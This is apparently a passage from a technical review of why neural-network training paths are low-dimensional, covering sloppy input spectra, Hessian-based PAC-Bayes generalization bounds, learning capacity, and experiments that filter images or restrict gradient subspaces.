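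The diagram also has a roughly straight line, with log T proportional to c, along which the paths have more dimensions than on either side. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the changing balance between the two parts. Such a line is plausible because the slowest direction takes about e^(c(n−1))/η steps to fit, which is 134 steps for c = 0.1 and 18,000 for c = 0.2.

When c is large and training is short, the paths are low-dimensional partly because the models have learned little and still resemble one another, so a low dimension does not mean that training has succeeded. This is a problem for one use that Mao and colleagues suggest for the diagram, finding the smallest model that can fit a given data set. The diagram counts the dimensions that the paths occupy, and every model in the calculation has enough parameters to fit the data exactly.

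### Stochastic gradients, weight decay and kernels

Mao and colleagues model the noise of *stochastic gradient descent*, which uses a random batch of b examples for each step, as Gaussian noise with the covariance of the inputs. The first line of the third lemma then becomes

4ρ^(−(i−1)) + (s₀²/η + η/b)/|y|².

Practitioners often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Doubling both leaves η/b unchanged but halves s₀²/η, so Mao and colleagues conclude that the variance of the starting weights must also double to keep the same ribbon.

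This extension is the weakest of the three. The gradient on one example is proportional to its residual, so real batch noise vanishes as the model approaches an exact fit, but the calculation assumes constant noise. Constant noise also adds to the spread at every step, so its contribution should grow in proportion to T. The derivation includes this factor of T, but the final bound omits it.

*Weight decay*, the deep-learning name for a ridge penalty, adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of K. The smallest eigenvalue grows by far the largest factor, so the range of rates narrows and the target part decays faster. With c = 0.2, 50 examples and a penalty of 0.01, the bound on the 11th eigenvalue drops from 6% to about 0.25%. Strictly, the equation for the residuals then holds only if they are measured from the final penalized fit, because a penalized model never reaches the targets.

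Kernel regression obeys the same equation as a linear model, so all three lemmas apply to a single kernel. Mao and colleagues also combine M different kernels to represent M network architectures. The bound then falls M times more slowly. With six kernels that each have the spectrum of the example above, the bound on the 50th eigenvalue is 14% of the first, even after long training.

Mao and colleagues infer that diverse networks can share a low-dimensional manifold only if the eigenvalues of all their effective kernels decay quickly. Fast decay alone is not enough, because the bound holds even if each kernel has different leading eigenvectors. The networks in the PNAS study shared a few dimensions across six architectures, so their kernels would also need similar leading eigenvectors, unless the shared start and end points of their training paths explain the overlap.

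### Linear and deep networks in one embedding

The empirical case for using linear models comes from Mao and colleagues, who extended the CIFAR-10 embedding from the PNAS study. They added linear classifiers trained on raw pixels, and others trained on pixels first passed through one or two layers of a *scattering transform*, a set of fixed filters with no learned weights. The linear classifiers did not fit the training images perfectly, whereas the deep networks all reached zero training error.

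The first two dimensions of the joint embedding explain about 71% of the stress, about as much as for the deep networks alone. Mao and colleagues then computed the axes from the linear models only and placed the other models in that space. The stress these axes explained for all the models together was close to that of the joint embedding. They explained less of the stress for the deep networks alone, but still represented those networks well.

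The comparison shows that linear and deep networks move in similar directions in prediction space. This supports the theory only modestly, because the PNAS study had already built a good embedding from only four points. Any set of models that moves from ignorance towards the truth would provide much of the information required to define the axes.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the PCA variances of the weights during training for a linear model on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and both resembled those of a random walk with drift. A linear model and a deep model can therefore have similar PCA spectra for reasons that have little to do with the data.

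### Which assumptions the result needs

The first lemma holds even though image spectra are not exactly exponential, because its proof uses only the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A power law with exponent 1.35 over 3,072 directions, which fits the leading part of the CIFAR-10 spectrum, gives a ratio of about 50,000 and a bound of 9% on the 11th eigenvalue. A spectrum that spans a factor of a million gives a bound of 18%, whether or not its decay is exponential. Low-dimensional paths are therefore not evidence that the data's spectrum decays exponentially. The position where the start part bends and the details of the phase diagram do depend on whether the decay is exponential.

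The first lemma also holds for any targets, including noisy or random labels. So it explains why the average path is simple, but it can't be used to tell a meaningful task from a meaningless one.

The assumption that the true weights are equally large in all directions matters more, because it sets |y|² and the shares of variance in the phase diagram. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, trained deep linear networks on images and found that the best weights were often larger along directions where the data vary little. Part of this could be noise, since the error in a fitted weight grows as the eigenvalue shrinks. If the pattern is real, the targets have more of their signal in slow directions than the theory assumes, so the models keep moving for longer.

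### When the kernel changes during training

Mao's dissertation gives three conditions under which the linear theory might apply to deep networks. The data must have a sloppy spectrum, training must start near ignorance, and the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix must not change much during training. Standard starting weights meet the second condition. The third is the most doubtful, because a deep network's kernel, unlike a linear model's, generally changes during training.

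The dissertation wrongly argues that the kernel of a two-layer linear network stays constant if the layers start out *balanced*, meaning roughly that their weights match in size. Multiplying each layer's weight matrix by its transpose gives two products. Gradient descent preserves the difference between these products, but the kernel depends on their sum. With one weight per layer, for example, the prediction is u·v·x and the kernel is proportional to u² + v². If u and v both start at 0.1 and the true product is 1, both grow to 1, and u² + v² grows from 0.02 to 2.

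Whether a deep linear network departs from the linear theory depends on how its weights and output are scaled. Hacohen and Weinshall proved that, with standard scaling and very wide layers, a network with L layers learns like a one-layer model, but L times faster. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently, at least for a while, as the theory requires.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, used a scaling that makes the output small at the start, so the weights have to move further. They calculated that after a single gradient step, every layer's kernel gains a rank-one term that points towards the targets. The term's strength is proportional to the square of the step size and to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6 for layer ℓ, so it is 30 times stronger in the fourth layer than in the first. The fixed-kernel assumption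 therefore fails from the first step, and more severely in deeper layers. However, this change need not add many dimensions to the paths, because all the networks that learn the same task would share it.

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, tested the assumption on small nonlinear networks that learned a sine curve. He recorded the changes in the weights and used the Jacobian to convert them into changes in the output. When he kept the Jacobian fixed at its initial value, the reconstruction became steadily less accurate during training. When he updated it along the path, ten directions in weight space reproduced the output almost perfectly after 20,000 epochs, with an average R² of 0.998 over 15 runs. The paths therefore stayed low-dimensional even though the kernel changed. A version of the network linearized at the start of training also predicted the learned curve well once trained, so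 an approximation can describe the path poorly and still predict the result well.

### The order of learning

Another test of the theory is the order in which networks learn images. Hacohen and Weinshall scored each image by how early and how often an ensemble of networks classified it correctly. The scores from linear and convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85. For images of cats and dogs, they also counted how many leading principal components a linear classifier needs to get each image right. Images that needed fewer components were learned earlier by the convolutional networks, with a correlation of −0.93.

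They then *whitened* the images, which makes the data vary equally in all directions, so the leading ones no longer have an advantage. Two groups of linear networks had learned the original images in nearly the same order, but they no longer agreed after whitening. Agreement between deep VGG-19 networks fell much less, except on the 20% of images they learned fastest, where it fell by about half. The input spectrum therefore explains much of what deep networks learn first, but something else keeps their later learning similar.

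Part of that may be structure that a linear model can't represent. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximated the eigenfunctions of common kernels by polynomials of the data. They predicted how the test error of kernel regression falls with more examples on several real image sets, using only the data's covariance matrix and the share of the target that each polynomial accounts for. Fully connected networks whose internal features changed during training also learned these polynomials in the predicted order. The data's spectrum can thus influence learning beyond the linear directions, even in networks that the proof of Mao and colleagues doesn't cover.

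## From the input spectrum to a generalization bound for deep networks

The linear theory describes the path of training but not a trained network's error on new data. Yang and colleagues argued that sloppy inputs make a trained network's Hessian and Fisher matrix sloppy, and that a sloppy Hessian limits this error. They proved much less about the first claim than about the second.

### What the inputs imply about curvature

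Take a network with weight matrices w⁰ to w^L, m classes, and an activation function whose slope never exceeds a (for ReLU and tanh, a is 1). Let ‖wʲ‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix wʲ stretches any vector. For any weights, Yang and colleagues prove that

trace of the Fisher matrix ≤ 2m·a^(2L) × trace of the input correlation matrix × Π‖wʲ‖² × Σ1/‖wʲ‖².

The same bound holds for the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. The proof bounds the gradient of a logit with respect to one layer's weights, which is the product of the activations entering that layer and the signal propagated back from the output. Each layer below multiplies the norm of the activations by at most a‖wʲ‖, and each layer above does the same to the returning signal. The bound on the squared gradient therefore contains the product of ‖wʲ‖² over all the other layers, and adding these bounds over the layers gives the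 sum at the end of the formula.

In a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, the norms cancel, and the Fisher trace is at most 2m times the input trace. With two hidden layers and weight matrices that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3, the norms contribute a further factor of 3⁶ × 3/9 = 243.

The theorem limits only the sum of the eigenvalues, so a spectrum of equal eigenvalues can satisfy it just as well as a sloppy one. The bound also depends on the inputs only through their total variance, and it would be the same if that variance were spread equally over all directions. The theorem therefore can't show that sloppy inputs cause a sloppy Hessian. Mao adds that the bound is very loose for trained networks. Once a network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, changing the logits hardly changes them, and the actual traces fall far below the bound.

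A second result bounds each eigenvalue of the logit's gradients, not just their sum, but only for one layer at a time. The bounds come from listing the eigenvalues of the activations entering the layer, repeating each one once for every unit in the next layer, and multiplying by a constant. Each gradient eigenvalue is at most the entry at the same position in this list. The repetition makes the bound decay very slowly. If the activation eigenvalues fall by a factor of e every 10 positions and the next layer has 600 units, the bound takes 6,000 positions to fall by the same factor. Mao gets a faster decay by assuming that the returning signals are sloppy as well.

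This lemma assumes sloppy activations, not sloppy inputs. Mao measured sloppy activations in networks trained on sloppy data, but he calls the link difficult to prove in general and offers two special cases. The first is the high-dimensional inner-product kernel from the section on decay rates, but a deep network's activations do not form such a kernel. The second is an infinitely wide network with bounded weights, whose activation eigenvalues have a finite sum and so must fall faster than 1/i. This condition is much weaker than exponential decay and would hold even if the inputs had a flat spectrum.

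### Large eigenvalues from random weights

Random weights can also produce a few dominant eigenvalues, even when the data have no structure. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, studied wide networks with random weights and independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. The Fisher matrix still had a few huge eigenvalues, and with softmax outputs their number equaled the number of classes.

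This happens because most networks have biases or activations with a nonzero mean. ReLU units, for example, never give a negative output, so the activations of any two inputs overlap. In a wide random layer without biases, the activation vectors of two perpendicular inputs, scaled to length 1, have an inner product of 1/π, or about 0.32. For 1,000 such inputs, the matrix of inner products has one eigenvalue of about 319 and 999 eigenvalues of about 0.68. The gradients contain these activations as factors, so they also have a common component.

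Karakida and colleagues calculate the mean, the mean square and the maximum of the eigenvalues. These quantities give little information about how the small eigenvalues decay, so the result doesn't conflict with the similar tails that Yang and colleagues measured in data and networks.

### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n examples. The measured error is an average of n independent outcomes, so it should be close to the error on new data. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.005.

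Choosing the best of M classifiers after seeing the data makes the measured error too optimistic, so the same guarantee requires adding ln M to ln(1/δ). Neural networks have continuous weights, which makes M infinite and this bound useless.

A *PAC-Bayes bound* replaces the count with probabilities. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution P over the weights, called the *prior*. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, which may depend on the data, and classifies each new input with weights drawn at random from Q. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P), which grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely. If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln M, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

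e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √((KL(Q, P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))),

where ê(Q) is the average training error of the random classifier and e(Q) is its average error on new data. A bound above 1 is *vacuous*, because no error rate can exceed 1.

Bounds based on the number of weights are usually vacuous for deep networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that on MNIST this happens with as few as 72 units in the first hidden layer. They trained a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights. They then used gradient descent on the mean and variance of every weight in Q to minimize the bound, which brought it down to 0.161.

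### Wide in sloppy directions, narrow in stiff ones

Yang and colleagues derived a good posterior by hand. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the starting weights w₀, with variance 1/ε in every direction. The posterior Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, which lie at a minimum of the loss. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, a posterior variance v raises the average loss by ½λv and adds ½(εv − 1 − ln(εv)) to the divergence.

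To keep the algebra simple, they minimize the loss plus KL/(2(n − 1)), without the square root. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = 1/(2(n − 1)λ + ε).

In a stiff direction the first term dominates, and Q must be narrow because random changes would spoil the fit. In a sloppy direction ε dominates, and Q keeps almost the full width of the prior, which costs nearly nothing. The two terms are equal when λ is

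τ = ε/(2(n − 1)),

and Yang and colleagues define the effective dimension of a network as the number of Hessian eigenvalues at or above this threshold. The posterior variance is smaller than the prior's by a share λ/(λ + τ), which is the same share of a direction that ridge regression fits.

When the best v is substituted back in, the rise in the loss exactly cancels part of the divergence, and each direction adds ln(1 + λ/τ)/(4(n − 1)) to the total. Because of the logarithm, the total is smaller when the eigenvalues are uneven. If the eigenvalues sum to 1,000τ and a single direction holds all of it, the total is ln 1,001, or 6.9, in units of 1/(4(n − 1)). If the same sum is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the total is 693 in those units. For a given trace, an even spectrum always gives the largest total.

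### The MNIST network in numbers

The worked example is the MNIST network with two hidden layers from the section on measured spectra, trained on the same 55,000 images. Its Hessian has 2,429 eigenvalues above the threshold, or 0.3% of the number of weights. Mao writes the simplified bound as the sum of these terms divided by 4(n − 1):

| Source of the cost | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,429 stiff directions | Σ(1 + ln(1 + λ/τ)) | 6,810 |
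| All the sloppy directions, with 1/c = 2,545 | 2/c | 5,090 |
| Distance from the starting weights | ε‖w − w₀‖² | 8,526 |
| Total | | 20,426 |

Dividing by 219,996 gives 0.093. This is not a valid bound because it leaves out the square root. Its closeness to the reported test error of 0.089 is a coincidence.

The same terms can go into the valid formula. The stiff directions contribute 6,810 − 2,429 = 4,381 to twice the divergence, the sloppy directions contribute at most 2,545, and the distance contributes 8,526, so the divergence is at most 7,726. The square root is then 0.265, and the logarithm of n/δ hardly changes it. If the quadratic approximation holds, randomizing the weights adds at most 0.023 to the training loss, which brings the total to about 0.29. The published figure of 0.32 is for a network with one hidden layer, so the two need not agree exactly.

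The test error of 0.089 is also for the network with one hidden layer, and it measures the randomized classifier. Dziugaite and Roy found an error of 0.018 for their trained network of the same shape and 0.034 for its randomized version. The posterior derived from the Hessian therefore seems to disturb the network more than the numerically optimized posterior does.

Part of the gap between 0.32 and 0.161 comes from the formula. Dziugaite and Roy report a sharper version that limits the divergence between two coins with biases ê(Q) and e(Q) to (KL + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1). With a KL of 7,726 and a training error of 0.023, this version gives a bound of about 0.20. Their optimized posterior for a network of the same shape as in the worked example had a KL of 6,534 and a bound of 0.186. A formula that uses only the Hessian's spectrum and the distance travelled therefore gives a bound close to the one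 from numerical optimization here.

The largest term, however, is the distance between the trained weights and the starting point, which does not come from the spectrum. Yang and colleagues reduce this term by changing the prior. They found that training moves the weights mostly in the stiff directions of the Fisher matrix, so the movement adds less to the bound if the prior is wide in those directions. PAC-Bayes theory allows the prior to depend on the data distribution but not on the training set, so Mao set aside 5,000 images to estimate the Fisher matrix for the prior.

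The bound does not need exponential decay either. The decay rate affects it only through the sum of the eigenvalues below the threshold, in units of τ. For the MNIST network this sum is 2,545. If the eigenvalues beyond position 2,429 fell as 1/i instead, the sum would be about 14,200 and the valid bound would rise from 0.29 to about 0.43, still below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two classes. A non-vacuous bound is therefore not evidence for exponential rather than power-law decay.

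### The threshold is a choice

The count of 2,429 depends on ε, which the user chooses. A threshold ten times lower would raise the count to about 8,300, and as ε goes to zero, every direction with a positive eigenvalue counts.

This freedom does little harm to the bound itself. Dziugaite and Roy allow the prior variance to take any value on a fixed grid and account for the choice by adding a term to the divergence. At the value where they start their optimization, this term is about 12, negligible beside a divergence of 5,144. One can also choose the value that minimizes the bound. The simplified expression is smallest when ε‖w − w₀‖² equals the smooth effective dimension. For the MNIST network, ε‖w − w₀‖² is 8,526 and the smooth effective dimension is below 5,000, so a somewhat lower threshold would have made the expression smaller. The count by itself is much more arbitrary, and comparing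 two networks by it makes sense only if they have the same prior and the same number of examples.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) instead sets the threshold equal to the weight-decay coefficient used in training, and proposes the resulting smooth count as a measure of flatness. It rejects the more common measure, the trace of the Hessian, partly because the *A-optimal* criterion in experimental design minimizes the trace of the inverse Hessian and so favours high curvature.

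### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that curvature can change while the network's function stays the same. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the first layer's Hessian entries by α² and multiplies the next layer's by α².

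For example, let the prediction for x = 1 be u·max(0, v), with a target of 1. At u = v = 1, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is u² + v² = 2. At u = 0.1 and v = 10, the function is identical, but the eigenvalue is about 100. With a threshold of 10, the effective dimension changes from 0 to 1. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, starting from any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. Measuring flatness by volume also fails, because every minimum with nonzero layers lies in a connected region of nearly equal loss with infinite volume.

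The PAC-Bayes bound stays valid at the rescaled weights, but it gets looser. In the example, the squared length of the weights grows from 2 to 100, so for a prior centred near zero the distance term grows along with the curvature. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a more general reply, which is that a Bayesian analysis depends on the ratio of the curvature to the strength of the regularization. Rescaling the parameters without rescaling the regularization changes the model, and when both are rescaled, the two changes cancel in the ratio. The term ln(1 + λ/τ) also depends on such a ratio.

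This defense of the bound works only if the prior changes with the weights. Yang and colleagues use one ε for all layers, so their count is a property of the particular weights training reached, not of the function the network computes.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, account for the symmetry by looking for the rescaling of the prior and posterior that minimizes the divergence. The bound remains valid because rescaling doesn't change the distribution of functions. Their algorithm provably finds the best fixed rescaling. In tests with fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it typically made the divergence about four times smaller. This roughly halved the bound, as expected, since the bound depends on the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. Describing each network by the products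 of its weights along paths from input to output could in theory reduce the divergence further, but they found no practical way to compute it in that form, even for Gaussian weights.

Another solution is to use only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how evenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread, using an entropy that stays the same when all of them are multiplied by the same constant. Nonlinear changes of the parameters still alter this entropy, and measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalization.

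### What a valid bound leaves open

Even a bound that survives rescaling may not explain why a network generalizes. Dziugaite and Roy also trained their network on randomly assigned labels, keeping the same architecture and images, and therefore the same input spectrum. The network fitted 99.3% of the training labels, but its test error was 51%. The optimized divergence rose from 5,144 to 201,131, and the bound was 1.352, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Sloppy inputs are therefore not enough for a good bound, because the labels also affect it through the Hessian and the distance the weights move.

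The bounds also rank networks badly by test error. Dziugaite and Roy's bound rose from 0.161 for one hidden layer of 600 units to 0.223 for two layers of 1,200, while the trained network's test error fell from 0.018 to 0.015. Yang and colleagues describe the idea that sloppy inputs aid generalization as a hypothesis, and they test it more directly by changing how fast the input spectrum decays.

### Learning capacity

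The dimension of a network can also be estimated without a Hessian. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, start from the test loss U as a function of the number of training examples N and define the capacity as

C = −N² × dU/dN.

If the data determine K parameter combinations, the test loss typically exceeds its final value by K/(2N), so C equals K/2. K excludes combinations that have no effect on the loss. The name comes from an analogy with heat capacity, in which 1/N corresponds to temperature.

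To estimate C, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, fitted a smooth curve and took its slope.

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
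| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 |

In each case the capacity is below 2% of the number of weights, in line with the small Hessian counts of Yang and colleagues. The two measures are related because the minimum of the training loss plus KL/N is −ln Z/N, where Z is the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior, and the capacity is N² times the second derivative of ln Z. But Chen and colleagues have to choose a particular ε to equate the capacity with the coefficient in the bound, so the result still depends on a free threshold.

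The capacity depends only on test losses, so rescaling a trained network's weights cannot change it. However, computing it requires measuring generalization at many sample sizes. Chen and colleagues report that a smaller capacity is associated with a lower test loss, but the rank correlations in their results are only 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for the recurrent network. On CIFAR-10, the wide ResNet has the larger estimated capacity and the lower test loss, 0.43 against 0.53, although the uncertainty ranges of the two capacities overlap.

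One could in principle infer the spectrum from how the capacity grows with N. In the linear model with noisy labels and equal weight variances, the excess error is proportional to the effective dimension divided by n, so the capacity grows roughly as ln n for an exponential spectrum and as n^(1/α) for a power law. Chen and colleagues instead fit a sigmoid in ln N, which levels off at large N by construction. They chose it because earlier polynomial fits had shown that shape, but slow logarithmic growth could look much the same over a limited range of sample sizes.

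## Experiments that change the spectrum or remove directions

Yang and colleagues tested whether sloppy inputs help networks generalize. They drew inputs from a 200-dimensional Gaussian distribution whose variances fall exponentially at rate c, and labelled them with a *teacher*, a network with fixed random weights. They then trained other networks, the *students*, until the students reproduced every training label. The students made fewer errors on new inputs as c increased.

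Raising c changes the task as well as the inputs, because the teacher's labels are computed from those inputs. At c = 0.5, ten of the 200 directions hold more than 99% of the variance, compared with 5.5% at c = 0.001. The labels at c = 0.5 therefore depend on little more than ten numbers, and a student needs fewer examples to learn them. So the experiment shows that a large network can benefit when only a few directions matter to the task. It can't show that a steep spectrum helps when the labels depend on the low-variance directions, and we saw that a steep spectrum can hurt linear models in that case. A random teacher is a favourable case, because its weights are about equally large in all directions and its labels contain no noise.

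### Training paths on sloppy and evenly spread data

In the PNAS study, Mao and colleagues used a similar design to test whether sloppy inputs also cause the narrow training paths they observed. Their teacher had one hidden layer of 50 units and sorted 5,000 training inputs into five classes. They compared c = 0.5 with c = 0.001, at which the largest variance is only 1.22 times the smallest. The 160 student configurations differed in depth, optimizer, batch size, weight decay and starting weights.

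The training paths were low-dimensional for both kinds of data. Ten dimensions explained most of the stress, though the paper gives the share as 87% in the main text and 99% in the appendix. They explained slightly less for the sloppy data. Mao and colleagues suspect that sloppy data make the optimization harder, so details such as the learning rate matter more and the runs spread out. Most of the extra spread near the end of training came from runs with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which can overshoot when the curvature differs greatly between directions.

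They also started networks far from ignorance, by drawing the weights without the usual scaling. Such a network begins nearly certain of one class for each input. With ten of these starting regions, ten dimensions still explained 85% of the stress. Which data set gave the simpler paths now depended on how many dimensions one counts:

| Where training starts | Higher explained stress in the top three dimensions | Higher explained stress with more dimensions |
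|---|---|---|
| Near ignorance | evenly spread data, slightly | evenly spread data, slightly |
| Far from ignorance | sloppy data | evenly spread data |

In their 2025 study of linear models, Mao and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the paths are not low-dimensional when networks start far from the usual place, and that the dimension rises further when the data are not sloppy. The earlier results support neither claim as it stands. The PNAS study describes the paths from distant starts as effectively low-dimensional, and sloppiness has the stated effect only in the top three dimensions. The 2025 phase diagram counts the dimensions that hold 95% of the variance, which will often be more than three.

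The linear theory fits the figures better than that summary does. In the theory, sloppier data slow the decay of the target part, which dominates when training starts near ignorance. But they also shorten the flat stretch of the start part, which matters most when training starts far from ignorance. Low-dimensional paths therefore do not require a steep input spectrum. With five classes and a common start, evenly spread inputs also produce them.

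The predictions are also redundant across images. Mao and colleagues computed an embedding of their CIFAR-10 networks from only 50 images, which leaves 450 free numbers per model instead of 450,000. The embedding still closely preserved the distances between models measured on the full set.

### Training on one band of an image

The teacher experiments use artificial labels. To find out which directions matter for real labels, Ramesh and colleagues removed parts of the images before training. They wrote each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, grouped the patterns into bands and kept only one band. The patterns were principal components, waves of different frequencies or wavelets, which are short, localized waves.

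| Training images | Test images | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, frequencies 30 to 45 only | same band | over 65% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, last band of principal components | same band | 20% | 10% |
| ImageNet, complete | without frequencies below 30 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ramesh and colleagues got more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet with every frequency band they tried, although people cannot recognize the pictures in the first row. Even randomly chosen frequencies that together held less than 20% of the power gave fairly good results on several tasks. The pattern was similar for optical flow, depth and labelling image regions, where low frequencies gave the smallest errors and adding higher ones soon stopped helping.

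Part of the difference between 65% and 20% comes from the size of the bands. Each band of principal components has the same number of directions, but a ring of frequencies contains more waves the further out it lies. The ring from 30 to 45 has about 3,500 waves per colour, five times as many as the disc from 0 to 15. A high-frequency band can therefore do well because it has many weak directions rather than informative ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same for all frequency bands but fell steadily from the first band of principal components to the last.

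The last row of the table shows which frequencies a network uses when it is trained on complete pictures. The accuracy of an ImageNet network trained this way fell to chance when the low frequencies were removed, although the remaining frequencies contain enough information for a network trained on them to classify the pictures. CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. This test somewhat exaggerates how much networks rely on the head of the spectrum, because the filtered pictures look unlike anything the networks saw in training. Another measure is the average gain in accuracy from adding a band to every possible combination of other bands. By this measure, the head was the most important part for CIFAR-10, but the tail also contributed.

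Ramesh and colleagues explain these results by redundancy. They split the information that two bands carry about the label into what both contain, what only one contains and what appears only when they are combined. Apart from the first few components, the bands had little unique information. The calculation treats the inputs and labels as jointly Gaussian, which is a rough approximation for class labels, but the training results also suggest redundancy.

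Redundancy would also help to explain why gradient descent succeeds on these tasks. The input spectra are so steep that fitting the smallest directions would take an enormous number of steps. If several different parts of the image each determine the label, the learner can reach a good solution through the large directions while barely fitting the small ones, even though the small ones also carry information about the label.

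### Equal numbers of directions or equal variance

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They trained a small residual network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. When they kept only the leading principal components, up to 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% test accuracy. When they kept only the trailing components, which held 20%, it reached 55%. The trailing components did better at every cut-off they tried and on every data set except those whose images have no background.

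Ramesh and colleagues compare bands of the spectrum with equal numbers of directions, while Balestriero and LeCun split it by variance. In CIFAR-10, five directions hold 90% of the variance, so a split at that point gives one network five numbers per image and the other 3,067. It would be surprising if the network with five numbers did better. Ramesh and colleagues make the same point in reply, noting that a tail with as much variance as the head has to include nearly all the eigenvectors.

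Both results can therefore be right, because the head is the most useful part of the image per direction, while the tail is the most useful per unit of variance. A classifier limited to ten directions should use the first ten, but using the share of variance to decide what to discard will remove most of the information about the class.

That second mistake is built into networks that learn by reconstruction. An *autoencoder* compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. Its loss is the squared error over all pixels, so directions with little variance add little to it. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the leading directions first and the trailing ones much more slowly. They then trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, identical except that one in each pair was also trained to predict the class. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on both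 training and test images had classification accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%. Directions that hardly affect reconstruction can therefore make a large difference to classification.

Balestriero and LeCun infer that this is why masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden patches of an image, need such long training before their features are useful for classification. Ramesh and colleagues doubt the inference because the head already predicts the labels well. They think the slow training may have other causes.

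Balestriero and LeCun also use a measure that does not depend on cutting by variance, which is how much of the structure of the labels a linear model can reproduce from the first k components. For images without a background, a fifth of the components was nearly enough. For TinyImageNet, the measure rose linearly with k, as if every direction contributed equally. But random labels would also give a straight line, because they have no preferred direction, so the result may only mean that a linear model of the pixels captures very little about these classes.

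### The gradient lies in a few stiff directions

Some studies remove directions from the space of weights, ranked by curvature, rather than from the data as the studies of filtered images do. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, took the k eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes, and measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the subspace they span. In one network with two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 weights, this subspace had ten dimensions. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training, as it did for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

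The subspace was also fairly stable after about 100 steps. The top ten eigenvectors kept spanning much the same space for a long time, while the span of the next ten changed quickly. If the gradient g lies almost entirely in a small fixed subspace, a step along its projection should lower the loss by nearly as much as a full step, about η|g|² for step size η. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

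For a wider range of networks they used a test that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the Hessian times g. This cosine should be about 0.87 for a random vector in the top subspace and nearly zero for a random vector in the whole weight space. It was 0.96 for several MNIST networks, 0.89 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with Adam, and 0.86 for networks trained on random labels. The gradient aligns with the stiff directions even when the labels are random, so the alignment is not evidence that these directions suit the task.

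### Training inside and outside that subspace

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conclusion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient's projection onto the top subspace averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training three copies of each network. The first used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the second used only the part of each update inside the top subspace, and the third used only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

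The copy confined to the top subspace stopped improving, and its loss rose slowly. The copy that removed the part of each update lying in this subspace, which was most of the update, learned as fast as the ordinary one. This was not a late-training effect, because at the switch the convolutional network had a training accuracy of only about 53% and the transformer 69%.

They explain this with a valley that has steep sides and a gently sloping floor. For example, in the loss ½(1000x² + y²), x is stiff and y is sloppy. At the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The gradient measures local steepness, so most of the remaining loss can lie in a direction where the slope is gentle and the minimum is far away.

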